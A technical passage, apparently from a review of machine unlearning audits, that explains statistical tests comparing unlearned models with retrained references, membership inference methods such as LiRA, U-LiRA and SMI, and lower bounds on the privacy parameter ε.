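| SSD | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Random labelling | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Retraining, half the steps | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Retraining, larger batches | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

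At ε = 0, the hockey-stick test rejected everything. At ε = 0.1, it rejected the half-trained models every time but rejected pruning and SSD only once each. An auditor who relied on the test at ε = 0.1 would have accused a provider that retrained from scratch and usually passed one that pruned a few neurons.

The test did not malfunction. Models trained for half as long really do have a different distribution, and the test detected that.

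The 4 out of 10 for larger batches is less informative. With so few repetitions, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The shuffling guarantee also covers only ε = 0, where both groups have identical distributions. The null at ε = 0.1 includes distributions that differ by up to a factor of 1.105. For example, if 52.5% of unlearned models and 47.5% of retrained ones have some fixed property, the ratio is right at that limit, but a simple shuffling test of that property with 500 models per group would reject about 47% of the time. The test by Ribero and colleagues picks the property from the data, so its rate may differ, but some of its four rejections could also come from differences that the null allows.

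Part of the problem goes away if the auditor and provider agree on a training recipe. A provider that retrains with the same settings as the reference draws its models from the reference distribution, so it fails the test at most 5% of the time at ε = 0. But this requires the original recipe, and Yoon and colleagues note that the training pipeline for a large language model may no longer be available.

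### How many models the test needs

The experiment used 5,000 trained networks of each of eight kinds, including the originals and the reference, for a total of 40,000. This was feasible only because the networks are tiny.

Detecting smaller differences would take far more. Ribero and colleagues prove that their test has power of at least 1 − β whenever the divergence exceeds a constant times

N^(−1/6) · √ln(1/min(α, β))

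where N is the number of models of each kind. This is the most favourable case their theorem allows. Halving the difference that the test is sure to detect takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many models, so 500 of each kind become 32,000. For an ordinary proportion, such as the hit rate of a planted mark, four times as many observations would be enough.

Stricter error rates also require more models to guarantee detection of the same difference. Lowering both α and β from 5% to 0.1% raises the guaranteed detectable difference by about 52%, and offsetting that takes about twelve times as many models. An auditor cannot use the theorem to calculate an exact sample size, because it does not give the constant and the test may do better than the bound in practice. But the theorem does suggest that a pass with a few hundred models is weak evidence against small differences.

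### Closer to the reference than to the original

To solve this, Ribero and colleagues ask whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models or to the originals. Their test comes from *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models* (2015), by Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues, who designed it to find out which of two image generators produces more realistic images.

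The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function k that is close to 1 for two similar observations and close to 0 for very different ones. For groups X and Y,

MMD² = average k within X + average k within Y − 2 × average k between X and Y

Let O be the distribution of original models. The null is that MMD(U, R) ≤ MMD(U, O), and the p-value is

Φ(−[MMD²(U, R) − MMD²(U, O)] / SE)

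where SE is the standard error of the difference. It takes into account that the same unlearned models appear in both distances, so their errors are correlated.

As the table shows, this test passed both kinds of honest retraining. Of the four approximate methods, it passed only random labelling and rejected fine-tuning, pruning and SSD every time. Ribero and colleagues caution that they used simplified versions of the methods and did not tune them, so the results do not rank the methods as a provider would use them.

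A model that is closer to the reference than to the original may still retain a lot of what it was meant to forget. When Bounliphone and colleagues gradually moved a distribution from one reference to another, the p-value swung from one extreme to the other around the halfway point. The test therefore has a built-in margin of half the distance between the original and the reference.

That margin is very wide for planted marks. In Athena's CIFAR-10 experiment, a mark worked 95.67% of the time in models trained on it and 7.75% of the time otherwise, so the halfway point is 51.7%. A model that still responded to a deleted user's mark half the time would pass a relative test on hit rates. The margin is also widest for the data that affected the model most, often the data people most want removed.

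The verdict can depend on which part of the model the auditor examines. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used random labelling to make CIFAR-10 models forget a whole class. Like retrained models, these models never gave the forgotten label. But a linear probe on their internal features still recognised 92.5% of the class, compared with 94.0% for the original model and 77.4% for the retrained one, so unlearning had closed only about 9% of the gap. This does not show that random labelling failed in Ribero and colleagues' experiment, where the task was to forget ten images rather than a class. Probe scores can also be hard to interpret. When Gao and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-100, the probe recognised it better in the retrained model (85.2%) than in the original (75.0%).

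Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, found a similar gap for SSD. They compared each unlearned model with ten retrained ones, scoring from 0 to 1 how similarly two models represent the same images. On the forgotten class, another retrained model scored 0.800, the original model 0.580 and the SSD model 0.603, although SSD had reduced accuracy on that class to zero.

Four of the seven methods tested scored lower than the untouched original model. One of them, UNSIR, scored 0.017 and cut accuracy on the retain set from 98% to 28%. A model this far from both the original and the reference could end up slightly closer to either, so the auditor would learn little about forgetting from the relative test.

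Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, notes that MMD detects broad shifts well but can miss an unusual output that appears only in response to one very specific prompt. A leaked phone number would be such an output. The hockey-stick divergence is in principle better suited to detecting these cases, but nobody has yet worked out the theory needed to use it in a three-sample test.

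### A null that includes every legitimate retraining

Ribero and colleagues also suggest a null hypothesis that would address the problem directly. Under this hypothesis, the unlearned models have the same distribution as models retrained on the retain set by *some* procedure. This is a composite null, meaning it contains many distributions instead of one. Retraining with larger batches or for half as long would satisfy it. They say a practical test for it remains an open problem.

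Statisticians have tests for simpler composite nulls, such as "these data follow a bell curve with some unknown mean". *Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels* (2021) describes the usual approach of finding the member of the family that best fits the data and then testing against it. The test has to allow for error in both steps. Finding the best-fitting bell curve takes a simple calculation, but every candidate retraining recipe needs its own sample of models. Comparing ten recipes with 500 models each would take 5,000 training runs, and the right recipe might not be among them.

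The null can also become too broad. Thudi and colleagues consider two people who contribute identical records, one of whom asks for deletion. A recipe that uses the remaining copy twice as often would reproduce the original model, so a provider that did nothing would satisfy the null. Their method of replacing batches extends this problem to records without an exact copy, because a recipe could use batches chosen to imitate the effect of the deleted data.

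Later work suggests that such imitation is difficult. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that existing attacks are easy to detect because their substitute batches do not reproduce the original gradients closely enough. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that batches that do are extremely rare among realistic data. These findings make a forged training log less of a threat, but they do not determine which recipes the null hypothesis should include. An auditor could limit the null to a range of batch sizes and training lengths, and require a rule for choosing batches that does not depend on the forget set. Both sides would have to agree on these limits before the audit.

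### Methods that cannot match retraining

Some unlearning methods cannot match a retrained model in general. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study what they call local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Providers often train language models in stages, for example on instructions, then mathematics, then safety. Two models that go through the same stages in different orders can end up with different weights, but a local method treats both the same way.

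Yu and colleagues prove their result for linear regression with more weights than data points. Let X hold the k forget examples and y their correct answers. Gradient ascent with step size η changes the weights θ by

new θ = θ + (2η/k) · Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

Let Δ be the difference between the weights of the two models. Subtracting one update from the other cancels y and leaves

new Δ = (I + (2η/k) · XᵀX) · Δ

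where I is the identity matrix. Every step therefore multiplies the part of the difference that involves the forget examples. If the factor is 1.1, that part is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. Once the two models are more than twice the allowed tolerance apart, they cannot both be within the tolerance of one retrained reference.

The argument is open to the objection that each model should have its own reference, retrained in the same order as the original. It still works for long runs, because the gap between the two references is fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. It is weaker for short runs, and providers do stop gradient ascent early to avoid ruining the model.

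Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with between 1 and 14 billion weights, on four datasets in sequence. The data to be forgotten, a set of safety refusals, came first, second, third or last. They then applied three local unlearning methods for only one pass through the refusals. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last. For the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematical accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points with the order of training. The experiments show that the result of unlearning depends on the training history, but they included no retrained references, so they do not measure how far each model was from its target.

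*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that the problem can arise without stages. A simple learner might store only the smallest positive example as its threshold. If one dataset has positive examples at 3, 5 and 8, and another has them at 3, 9 and 12, both produce a threshold of 3. When someone asks to delete the 3, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second, but a method given only the model and the deleted example cannot determine which is right.

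This sets a lower bound on ε. Suppose the reference procedure adds a little noise and returns a threshold near the correct one 99% of the time. The unlearning method has the same output distribution in both cases, so for at least one dataset it must miss the correct threshold at least half the time. With δ = 0, the definition of certified unlearning then requires e^ε ≥ 0.5/0.01 = 50, so ε must be at least 3.9. An auditor with the right reference could detect the failure with 50% power at a 1% significance level.

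A provider can avoid this by storing more information about the training data in the model, which is awkward because unlearning is meant to protect privacy. For threshold learners, Radić and colleagues show that supporting up to m deletions requires storing on the order of m times as much information as ordinary training does.

Neither result applies to methods that use the retain set, such as the Newton step of Guo and colleagues. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that change the original training to prepare for deletion. Ribero writes that a model always keeps a permanent footprint of deleted data unless it retraces its original training. This goes further than the theorem of Yu and colleagues, which shows only a mismatch with retraining. Honest retraining with larger batches also produces a mismatch.

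### What remains of "forgotten" as a null

If "forgotten" means having exactly the same distribution as a retrained reference, the null hypothesis is usually false for a local unlearning method. Ribero and colleagues prove that the power of their test approaches 100% as the number of models grows, so a provider using such a method will fail if the auditor trains enough models. A pass would mainly show that the sample was small. The level α still limits false accusations, but only against providers that match the reference exactly, and hardly any provider of approximate unlearning does.

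A test must allow some difference, but a general allowance such as ε = 0.1 doesn't isolate the effect of the data if most of the difference comes from batch size or training time. The relative test comes closer to measuring that effect, and an auditor could make it stricter by requiring a model to move 95% of the way from the original to the reference instead of halfway. For the planted marks, this would lower the permitted hit rate from 51.7% to 12.1%. The stricter test would work only where the original and the reference differ enough to measure, which they may not for an ordinary photograph.

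If the null hypothesis is "not forgotten", the impossibility results do not lead to false accusations. But a provider that uses a local method may be unable to get its model certified as close to a retrained one, whether or not the model reveals anything about the deleted data.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep retraining as the standard for unlearning. Yu and colleagues think the definition of unlearning needs rethinking when a model's training history is hard to obtain. Yoon and colleagues respond to this kind of argument that a goal stays the same even if it is hard to reach. They ask providers who have no retrained model for comparison to justify a substitute or make a different claim, such as that the model no longer discloses the data.

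## Membership inference as the auditor's test

A two-sample test compares whole groups of models, so it also picks up differences in batch size and training time. An auditor can avoid much of this by using membership inference, which checks, one example at a time, whether the model's answer looks more like its answers to data it trained on or to data it never saw. Privacy researchers developed the method as an attack, because learning that someone's record was in a medical study can reveal that the person has the disease.

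### A likelihood ratio for each example

The simplest attack measures the loss, the model's error on an example, and classifies examples with a low loss as training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on half of the dataset. It was correct 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack's confidence was highest, only 48% had been in the training data, because an easy photograph has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

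The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues proposed instead, allows for how easy each example is:

1. The auditor trains many "shadow models" in the same way as the model under test, on random subsets of similar data. Some subsets include the example and others do not.
2. For each shadow model, the auditor takes the probability p of the correct label and converts it to a score, φ = ln(p/(1 − p)). This spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1 and makes the scores roughly bell-shaped.
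3. The auditor fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the example and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. The auditor computes the score of the model under test and divides the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve.

A high ratio suggests that the model trained on the example. The null hypothesis is that it did not, so the cut-off for the ratio sets the false-positive rate.

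Suppose the scores average 6 with the example and 3 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 99.5% has a score of 5.3, which is about 11 times as likely under the first curve as under the second. But an auditor testing at the 0.1% level would not flag the example, because the cut-off is a score of 6.09. The test has a power of 46% at that cut-off.

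By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test at a given significance level has more power than one based on the likelihood ratio. Here that means the ratio for the whole model, which nobody can compute. LiRA replaces the model with a single score and the true distributions with fitted curves, so a stronger attack may exist.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Many evaluations report balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half of the examples come from the training data. Suppose a provider unlearns 1,000 examples, but the model fully retains ten of them. An attack recognises those ten every time and flags 0.1% of everything else. It then flags about 11 of the 1,000 forgotten examples and one of 1,000 examples that the model never trained on. Its balanced accuracy is

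(1.1% + 99.9%)/2 = 50.5%

which looks like near-perfect forgetting. But the detection rate of 1.1% is eleven times the false-positive rate. If the model had forgotten everything and the flags were independent, 11 or more would occur about once in 100 million audits.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the loss attack, which had 60% accuracy, detected no training examples. LiRA detected about ten times as many training examples at low false-positive rates as earlier attacks did.

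### Unlearned or never trained

Ordinary LiRA is the wrong test for unlearning because unlearned examples may look like neither training data nor unseen data. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) adapts LiRA into U-LiRA, in which the first group of shadow models trains on the example and then unlearns it. The second group still never trains on it.

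The bell curves from the earlier example show the difference. The table assumes that unlearning changes the average score but leaves the standard deviation at 1.

| Average score after unlearning | Ordinary LiRA says "trained on" | U-LiRA's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (no change) | 93% | 93% |
| 4 (partly forgotten) | 31% | 69% |
| 3 (same as never trained) | 7% | 50% |
| 0 (pushed too far) | almost never | 93% |

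In the last row, unlearning has made the model unusually bad at the example. Ordinary LiRA treats this as success, but U-LiRA detects it.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. From each one they made 40 unlearned models, each made to forget 200 images from one class. They used half of the resulting 10,240 models as shadow models and attacked the other half. The comparison models that had never trained on a target image had also unlearned other images, so general side effects of unlearning appeared on both sides.

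With no unlearning, both U-LiRA and a simpler attack that uses one rule for all examples were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, SCRUB and a method that encourages sparse weights, the simpler attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the simpler attack. An auditor with only the simpler attack would have greatly overestimated how well these methods worked.

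Unlearning also affected people who had not asked for their data to be removed. NegGrad+, which trains in reverse on the forget set while training normally on the retain set, made the attack more successful on nearly 70% of the retained examples. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the extra training on the retain set causes overfitting.

They also fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 handcrafted ones: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts and 100 false statements. They then tried to remove one group at a time. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for the private facts and false statements. For the random strings, it dropped at first, but one method worked best after two passes, and by its tenth pass the strings were as easy to detect as before unlearning.

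The language-model result is harder to interpret. The comparison models had trained on only the 1,000 ordinary examples, while a proper retrained reference would also have trained on the other 200 handcrafted ones. The comparison models also had not gone through unlearning, so these differences could explain some of U-LiRA's success.

These figures date from 2024, and the image models were easy to attack. They were only 73% accurate on new images, and Hayes and colleagues had turned off data augmentation, which varies the training images to reduce overfitting. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that standard measures against overfitting greatly weaken LiRA, and that starting from a pretrained model weakens it further. U-LiRA now takes less compute. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) used a version with 50 base models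 instead of 256.

### The competition's estimate for each example

The organisers of the 2023 NeurIPS competition used a similar idea to score entries. Entrants had to make an age-estimation model forget some of the people whose face photographs it was trained on. Triantafillou and colleagues ran each entry 512 times and trained 512 reference models without those people's photographs. For each forgotten photograph, this gave two sets of 512 scores, calculated the same way as LiRA's.

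They tried many cut-offs instead of fitting bell curves. Some rules used one cut-off, and others used two to catch cases where one set of scores was bunched inside the other. They converted each rule's error rates into an estimate of ε and kept the largest, because unlearning must withstand the strongest attack. With 512 models on each side, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512, so the largest finite estimate is about 6.2.

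Taking the maximum can overstate ε. If five unlearned models and only one retrained model happen to lie above an extreme cut-off, the estimate is ln 5, or about 1.6, even if the unlearning was perfect. Triantafillou and colleagues checked for this by choosing the rule on one set of models and testing it on another. The forgetting scores improved somewhat, but the ranking of the methods did not change. These estimates are useful for comparing methods, but they are not lower bounds on ε, because a lower bound requires a confidence level.

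The competition attracted 1,121 teams, and several of the top entries beat the existing methods, even after Triantafillou and colleagues tuned those methods to the same score. The entry that forgot best reset 99% of the weights in most of the network and then retrained on the retain set, but it also lost the most points for reduced accuracy. Some photographs had estimates close to the maximum under all 12 methods analysed, so none of those methods forgot them well.

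The results are also evidence against the popular shortcut of comparing the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. Several methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores.

An auditor who relied on the forgetting score could also miss failures on a few photographs. Each photograph earns points that halve with every 0.5 increase in its ε. The score is the average over all photographs, so a method that failed completely on 1% of them would lose only about 1% of its score. Triantafillou and colleagues considered using the worst photograph instead but decided against it because many methods had similar worst cases. That makes sense for ranking entries, but an auditor acting for the people in the photographs would want to know the worst case.

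### Why swap the forgotten and unseen data

With a single released model, the auditor can compare its answers on the forget set with its answers on unseen examples. But the forget set may be easier than the unseen examples, and then even a model retrained without it will appear to have been trained on it.

Tu and colleagues address this with the unlearning sample inference game. It starts by randomly splitting the data into a retain set, a forget set and an unseen set of the same size as the forget set. The provider trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. An attacker receives the resulting model and examples from either the forget set or the unseen set, and has to guess which set they came from. The attacker's advantage is the gap between how often it guesses "forgotten" for forget-set examples and for unseen examples, averaged over all possible splits.

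Averaging over every split is impractical, but averaging over two is enough if the second swaps the forgotten and unseen sets. Suppose an attack flags confident answers, and a retrained model answers confidently on 60% of set A and 50% of set B.

| Model | Advantage when A is forgotten | Advantage when B is forgotten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 60% − 50% = +10 points | 50% − 60% = −10 points | 0 |
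| Trace adds 20 points to the forgotten set | 80% − 50% = +30 points | 70% − 60% = +10 points | 20 points |

The cancellation is exact for retraining because the retain set is the same in both rounds, so the retrained models come from the same distribution. Any bias towards A in the first round counts against the attacker in the second.

Tu and colleagues prove that, for almost any pair of unrelated random splits, some attack would have a perfect advantage even against retraining. The attack could succeed by recognising the examples, without learning anything from the model. A fixed list of examples doesn't help with a swapped pair, because every example on the list is forgotten in one split and unseen in the other.

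The swap requires a second round of training and unlearning, with set B in the training data. An auditor can do this when testing an algorithm, but not when testing one model that the provider has already released.

### Estimating the share still remembered

*SMI* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that membership attacks are the wrong tool altogether, because they learn to separate training data from unseen data, while an audit concerns unlearned data, which may resemble neither. An attack can therefore fail even when the model has not forgotten the data. This objection is sound for ordinary LiRA, as the table of shifted scores shows, but it applies much less to U-LiRA, whose shadow models go through unlearning.

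Sun and colleagues say they prove that this mismatch is unavoidable. What they derive is an upper limit on the attack's error. It includes a term that grows with the distance between the data used to build the attack and the unlearned data:

√(½ · ln(largest ratio of the two densities))

A larger upper limit allows more errors but does not show that any occur. The term is also above zero for a perfectly retrained model, because the attack learns from a mixture of training and unseen data, while the forgotten examples are now all unseen. Once the density ratio exceeds about 7.4, the limit is above 100% and no longer restricts the error rate. The proof therefore supports a warning about mismatched data, but not the claim that membership attacks must fail.

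Their alternative, Statistical Membership Inference (SMI), skips the verdict on each example and estimates what share of the forget set the model has forgotten. It treats the model's internal features for the forget set as a mixture:

forget set ≈ (1 − ρ) · training data + ρ · unseen data

Here ρ is the share forgotten, and 1 − ρ is the share still remembered. The more accurate version summarises each group by a kernel average, much like the averages in the MMD. If m, n and u are the averages for training, unseen and forgotten data, the estimate is

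ρ = ⟨u − m, n − m⟩ / ‖n − m‖²

with values below 0 or above 1 set to the nearest limit. This measures how far the forget set has moved along the line from training data to unseen data. A value of 0.6 could mean that the model has forgotten 60% of the examples completely, or that every example has moved 60% of the way.

SMI needs no shadow models. Sun and colleagues report that one SMI audit takes about four seconds, while training a single shadow model takes 41 minutes. But the auditor needs the model's internal features and at least 20 forgotten examples per class.

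The correct estimate for a retrained model is 100% forgotten, but SMI's estimates ranged from about 90% to 94%. Sun and colleagues take these as evidence that SMI is more accurate than the membership attacks in the comparison, whose estimates were further from 100%. However, a method that always output 100% would have won this comparison. SMI's lower estimates for approximate methods are better evidence. On one CIFAR-100 task, it estimated 90% for retraining, 76% for SCRUB, 63% for fine-tuning and 33% for a method called Fisher forgetting.

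An error of 6 to 10 points is too large to detect that the provider retained ten of 1,000 examples, because the true share forgotten is 99%. SMI also depends on the mixture assumption. Sun and colleagues found that an attacker who fakes unlearning with adversarial examples can push the estimate far above 10, though it should never exceed 1. They suggest treating such a value as a warning, but an auditor who applies the published limits to the estimate would see only a perfect score of 1.

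### What a valid error rate requires

A detection rate means little unless the auditor knows how often the attack flags data that the model never trained on. In the earlier example, the auditor expected one false flag in 1,000 and saw 11 flags. If the true false-positive rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, a model that had forgotten everything would still produce about ten flags, almost as many as the auditor saw.

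Auditors usually set the cut-off using shadow models, which imitate the model under test imperfectly. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the resulting false-positive rates miss their targets. As a result, the share of flagged examples that were in the training data often fell from nearly 100% to much less, especially when few of the examples tested were training examples.

An auditor can also compare forgotten examples with examples the model never trained on. If a forgotten example is interchangeable with 999 of these unseen examples, its score will be the highest of the 1,000 only 0.1% of the time. This method doesn't require shadow models or an assumption that scores follow a bell curve. But if the auditor uses the highest of those 999 scores as the cut-off for the whole forget set, there is a one in 20 chance that the true false-positive rate will be above 0.3%.

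To be interchangeable with the forget set, the unseen examples must come from the same distribution, and the auditor must be sure that they were not in the training data. Both conditions are hard to meet after the fact, because people who ask for deletion may differ from those who do not, and the provider may be the only one who knows what else it trained on. Any "unseen" examples that were in the training data raise the cut-off and make false certification more likely.

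The same difficulty arises when a publisher tries to prove that a model trained on its articles. If the publisher compares articles from before the model's release with later ones, an attack could separate the two groups by topic alone, even if the model had trained on neither. To get a valid error rate, the publisher needs to know how a model trained without the older articles would score them, and no such model exists. The publisher can avoid this problem by choosing at random, as Huang and colleagues do with their secret word pairs. It could write many versions of a sentence, publish one at random and use the others for comparison.

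An unlearning audit is easier in one respect, because the provider usually admits that it trained on the data. The auditor still has to show that a trace remains, which requires a fair comparison with unseen data. An auditor who is involved before training can make that comparison possible by setting aside a random part of the data.

Even a valid test may not identify which records the model has memorized. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the examples LiRA flags at very low false-positive rates change considerably from one training run to the next, although the overall ranking of examples is more stable. An unexpectedly high number of flags is therefore stronger evidence about the forget set as a whole than about any one person's record.

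### When the attack finds nothing

A successful attack with a valid error rate refutes the claim that the forget set looks like data the model never trained on. It does not show that the model can still use the data, because unlearning that goes too far also makes examples easy to detect.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, since the attack may be poor. Most existing attacks also judge each example separately, so they can miss a faint trace spread across many examples.

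If the provider still has the original model, the auditor can measure the attack's power by running it on that model first. If the attack cannot detect the forget set before unlearning, its failure afterwards is not evidence that unlearning worked. Suppose the attack detects 2% of the forget set in the original model, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the unlearned model fully retains ten typical examples, the attack will miss all ten about 82% of the time. This check measures power only for examples that the model fully retains, and unlearning may leave partial traces that are harder to detect.

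## Testing a claimed ε, and how many training runs it takes

Privacy auditing uses the error rates of a membership attack to test the value of ε that a certified provider promises. The auditor repeats training and unlearning many times, counts how often the attack gives the wrong answer, and calculates the smallest ε that would allow error rates that low. This is a lower bound on the actual ε, so if it is above the promised value, the provider's guarantee is false.

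### From error counts to a bound

Certified unlearning requires e^ε · α + β ≥ 1 − δ, and the same with α and β swapped. Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − β)/α)

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − α)/β)

If a test wrongly flags 5% of reference models and misses 20% of unlearned ones, ε must be at least ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8, when δ is negligible.

This holds for the true error rates, but the auditor only has error counts. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the example of an attack that correctly flags one case out of many with an observed false-positive rate of zero, so the formula yields an infinite ε. Two more trials could add one false positive and one miss, and the bound would fall to zero.

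Auditors therefore replace each error rate with an upper confidence limit, usually the Clopper–Pearson limit, which comes from the exact binomial distribution. It is the highest error rate at which a count this low would still be reasonably likely. Writing the limits as α_high and β_high, the calculation in *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) becomes

ε lower bound = max{0, ln((1 − δ − β_high)/α_high), ln((1 − δ − α_high)/β_high)}

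If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being too low, the bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

The auditor must also fix the test's cut-off in advance, as *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) explains. But a cut-off chosen blindly may give a bound far below the true value, so auditors often choose it using a separate set of runs.

### The most that n trials can show

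Suppose the test makes no errors in n trials under each hypothesis. The upper limit u on each error rate then satisfies (1 − u)^n = 0.025, so

u = 1 − 0.025^(1/n) ≈ 3.7/n

Substituting this into the formula gives about ln(n/3.7) as the largest ε the audit can show, however much the algorithm leaks. The table uses the exact limit, which matters for small n.

| Trials per hypothesis, no errors | Largest ε lower bound |
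|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 |

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) also finds that the range grows only logarithmically with the number of samples, so each extra unit of ε takes about 2.7 times as many trials. Showing that ε exceeds 1 takes at least 12 trials per hypothesis without an error, and showing that it exceeds 20 would take about 1.8 billion. In unlearning, each trial normally involves training a model and then unlearning the data.

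Two results from Sarmasarkar and colleagues fit this table. No algorithm could fail their ten-run audit, which compared models that had unlearned one forget set with models that had unlearned another. Each forget set had about five runs, and with five runs the ceiling on the lower bound for ε is zero. With 200,000 test points, or about 100,000 per hypothesis, the bound stopped rising at 10.2.

### Many guesses from each run

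An auditor can get more evidence from each run by guessing about many examples at once. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), by Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, does this for differential privacy. The auditor includes or leaves out each example at random, trains one model, and guesses which examples were included. With δ = 0, differential privacy means that a guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

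If 75 of 100 guesses are right, solving for ε gives ln 3, or about 1.1. Allowing for chance, the lower bound at 95% confidence is 0.70. The auditor may also skip examples it is unsure about. At δ = 10⁻⁴, choosing which 100 of 1,000 examples to guess lowers the bound only from 0.699 to 0.673 if 75 guesses are still right. Guesses about the same model are not independent, but *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) proves that the method still gives a valid lower bound.

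Sarmasarkar and colleagues adapt this to unlearning. Their auditor knows the algorithms, the starting weights and the order of the batches, but not the other random choices in a run. It divides the candidate forget data into m batches and repeats these steps:

1. Pick half of the batches at random, train a model on them and the retain set, then unlearn them.
2. Guess "in" for r/2 of the m batches and "out" for another r/2, and abstain on the rest.
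3. Count the correct guesses. This is the overlap score, and guessing at random gives r/2 on average.

The auditor guesses using likelihood ratios like LiRA's, which it calibrates on separate runs. It then averages the overlap scores and calculates how large ε must be to explain the average.

This design avoids the batch size and training time problems that affected the two-sample tests. Every run uses the same recipe, and only the random draw determines which batches go into training. If the guesses reliably beat chance, the unlearned batches must have left a trace.

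A drawback of this audit is that it compares unlearned models with one another, while certified unlearning compares an unlearned model with a reference. Two models that are each within ε of the same reference can be up to 2ε apart, so Sarmasarkar and colleagues halve the auditor's bound on the distance between unlearned models to get a bound on ε.

They also restrict the main test to δ = 0. Going through the reference multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε, and their formula for a positive δ then multiplies the result by the number of possible sets of guesses. With 4,500 single-image batches and 2,000 guesses, that number has more than 1,900 digits, so even δ = 10⁻¹⁰ makes the test useless.

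This restriction matters because most of the audited certificates use Gaussian noise and hold only for a positive δ. Gaussian noise has no finite ε at δ = 0, because the ratio between two shifted bell curves exceeds any limit far enough into the tails. A large bound from this audit would therefore not strictly refute an (ε,δ) certificate.

### What an ε of 80 means

Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-100, with 4,500 images as candidates for forgetting. They chose the candidates at random in the random split, and from largely different classes than the retain set in the class split.

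| Method | Guarantee | Images per batch | ε bound, random split | ε bound, class split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | Convex losses only | 1 | 142.5 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | None | 1 | 81.5 | 84 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | None | 1 | 79.5 | 86 |
| Model clipping (Koloskova and colleagues) | ε = 100,000 | 750 | 0 | 0 |

The Hessian-based update is a Newton step with added noise. The proof of its guarantee assumes a convex loss, which a neural network doesn't have, and the audit shows that the guarantee does not hold for the network tested. After the update, the model still classified 67% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 51% of test images. Ten times as much noise reduced the bound from 142.5 to 0.2, but also reduced test accuracy to 19%.

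By the formula, a bound of 81.5 on ε corresponds to correct guesses on about 66% of the 3,000 images the auditor guessed about in each run. The auditor was therefore far from certain about individual images, even though an ε of 81.5 sounds like a total failure to forget (e^81.5 has 36 digits). If ε described the protection of one image, a success rate of 66% would imply an ε of only ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.7.

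The two figures differ because certified unlearning protects the whole forget set at once, here 2,250 images per run, and weak traces of each image add up to strong evidence about the set. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning left a trace, but 81.5 does not measure the exposure of someone with one photograph in the forget set.

The results also depend on the data. On a model trained on Shakespeare's plays, fine-tuning had a bound of 16 and gradient ascent only 0.17, although the two methods had similar bounds on images.

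### Why zero is weak evidence for model clipping

Sarmasarkar and colleagues see a sharp separation between certified methods, with bounds near zero, and uncertified ones, with bounds in the tens or higher. But they audited the two groups with different batch sizes. One image per batch gave 4,500 batches to guess about, while 750 images per batch gave only six.

Six batches can be split into halves in 20 ways. Under the audit's assumptions, the chance of guessing the right split is at most

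e^(2ε)/(e^(2ε) + 19)

Even if the auditor guessed the right split in all 100 runs, the six-batch audit could show only that ε is above about 3.2, so no result from it could have contradicted a claim of ε = 4, let alone ε = 100,000. The same calculation for 3,000 guesses about 4,500 single images gives a ceiling above 1,000.

Their own results for gradient ascent show how much batch size matters. For each size, the table gives the largest bound across different numbers of guesses.

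| Images per batch | Number of batches | Largest ε bound for gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 450 | 65.2 |
| 100 | 45 | 13.3 |
| 500 | 9 | 1.3 |

The unlearning method is the same in every row. At 100 images per batch, 13.3 is the highest bound that ten runs could give, so the auditor must have guessed perfectly every time. Most of the difference between 80 and zero could therefore come from the audit's design.

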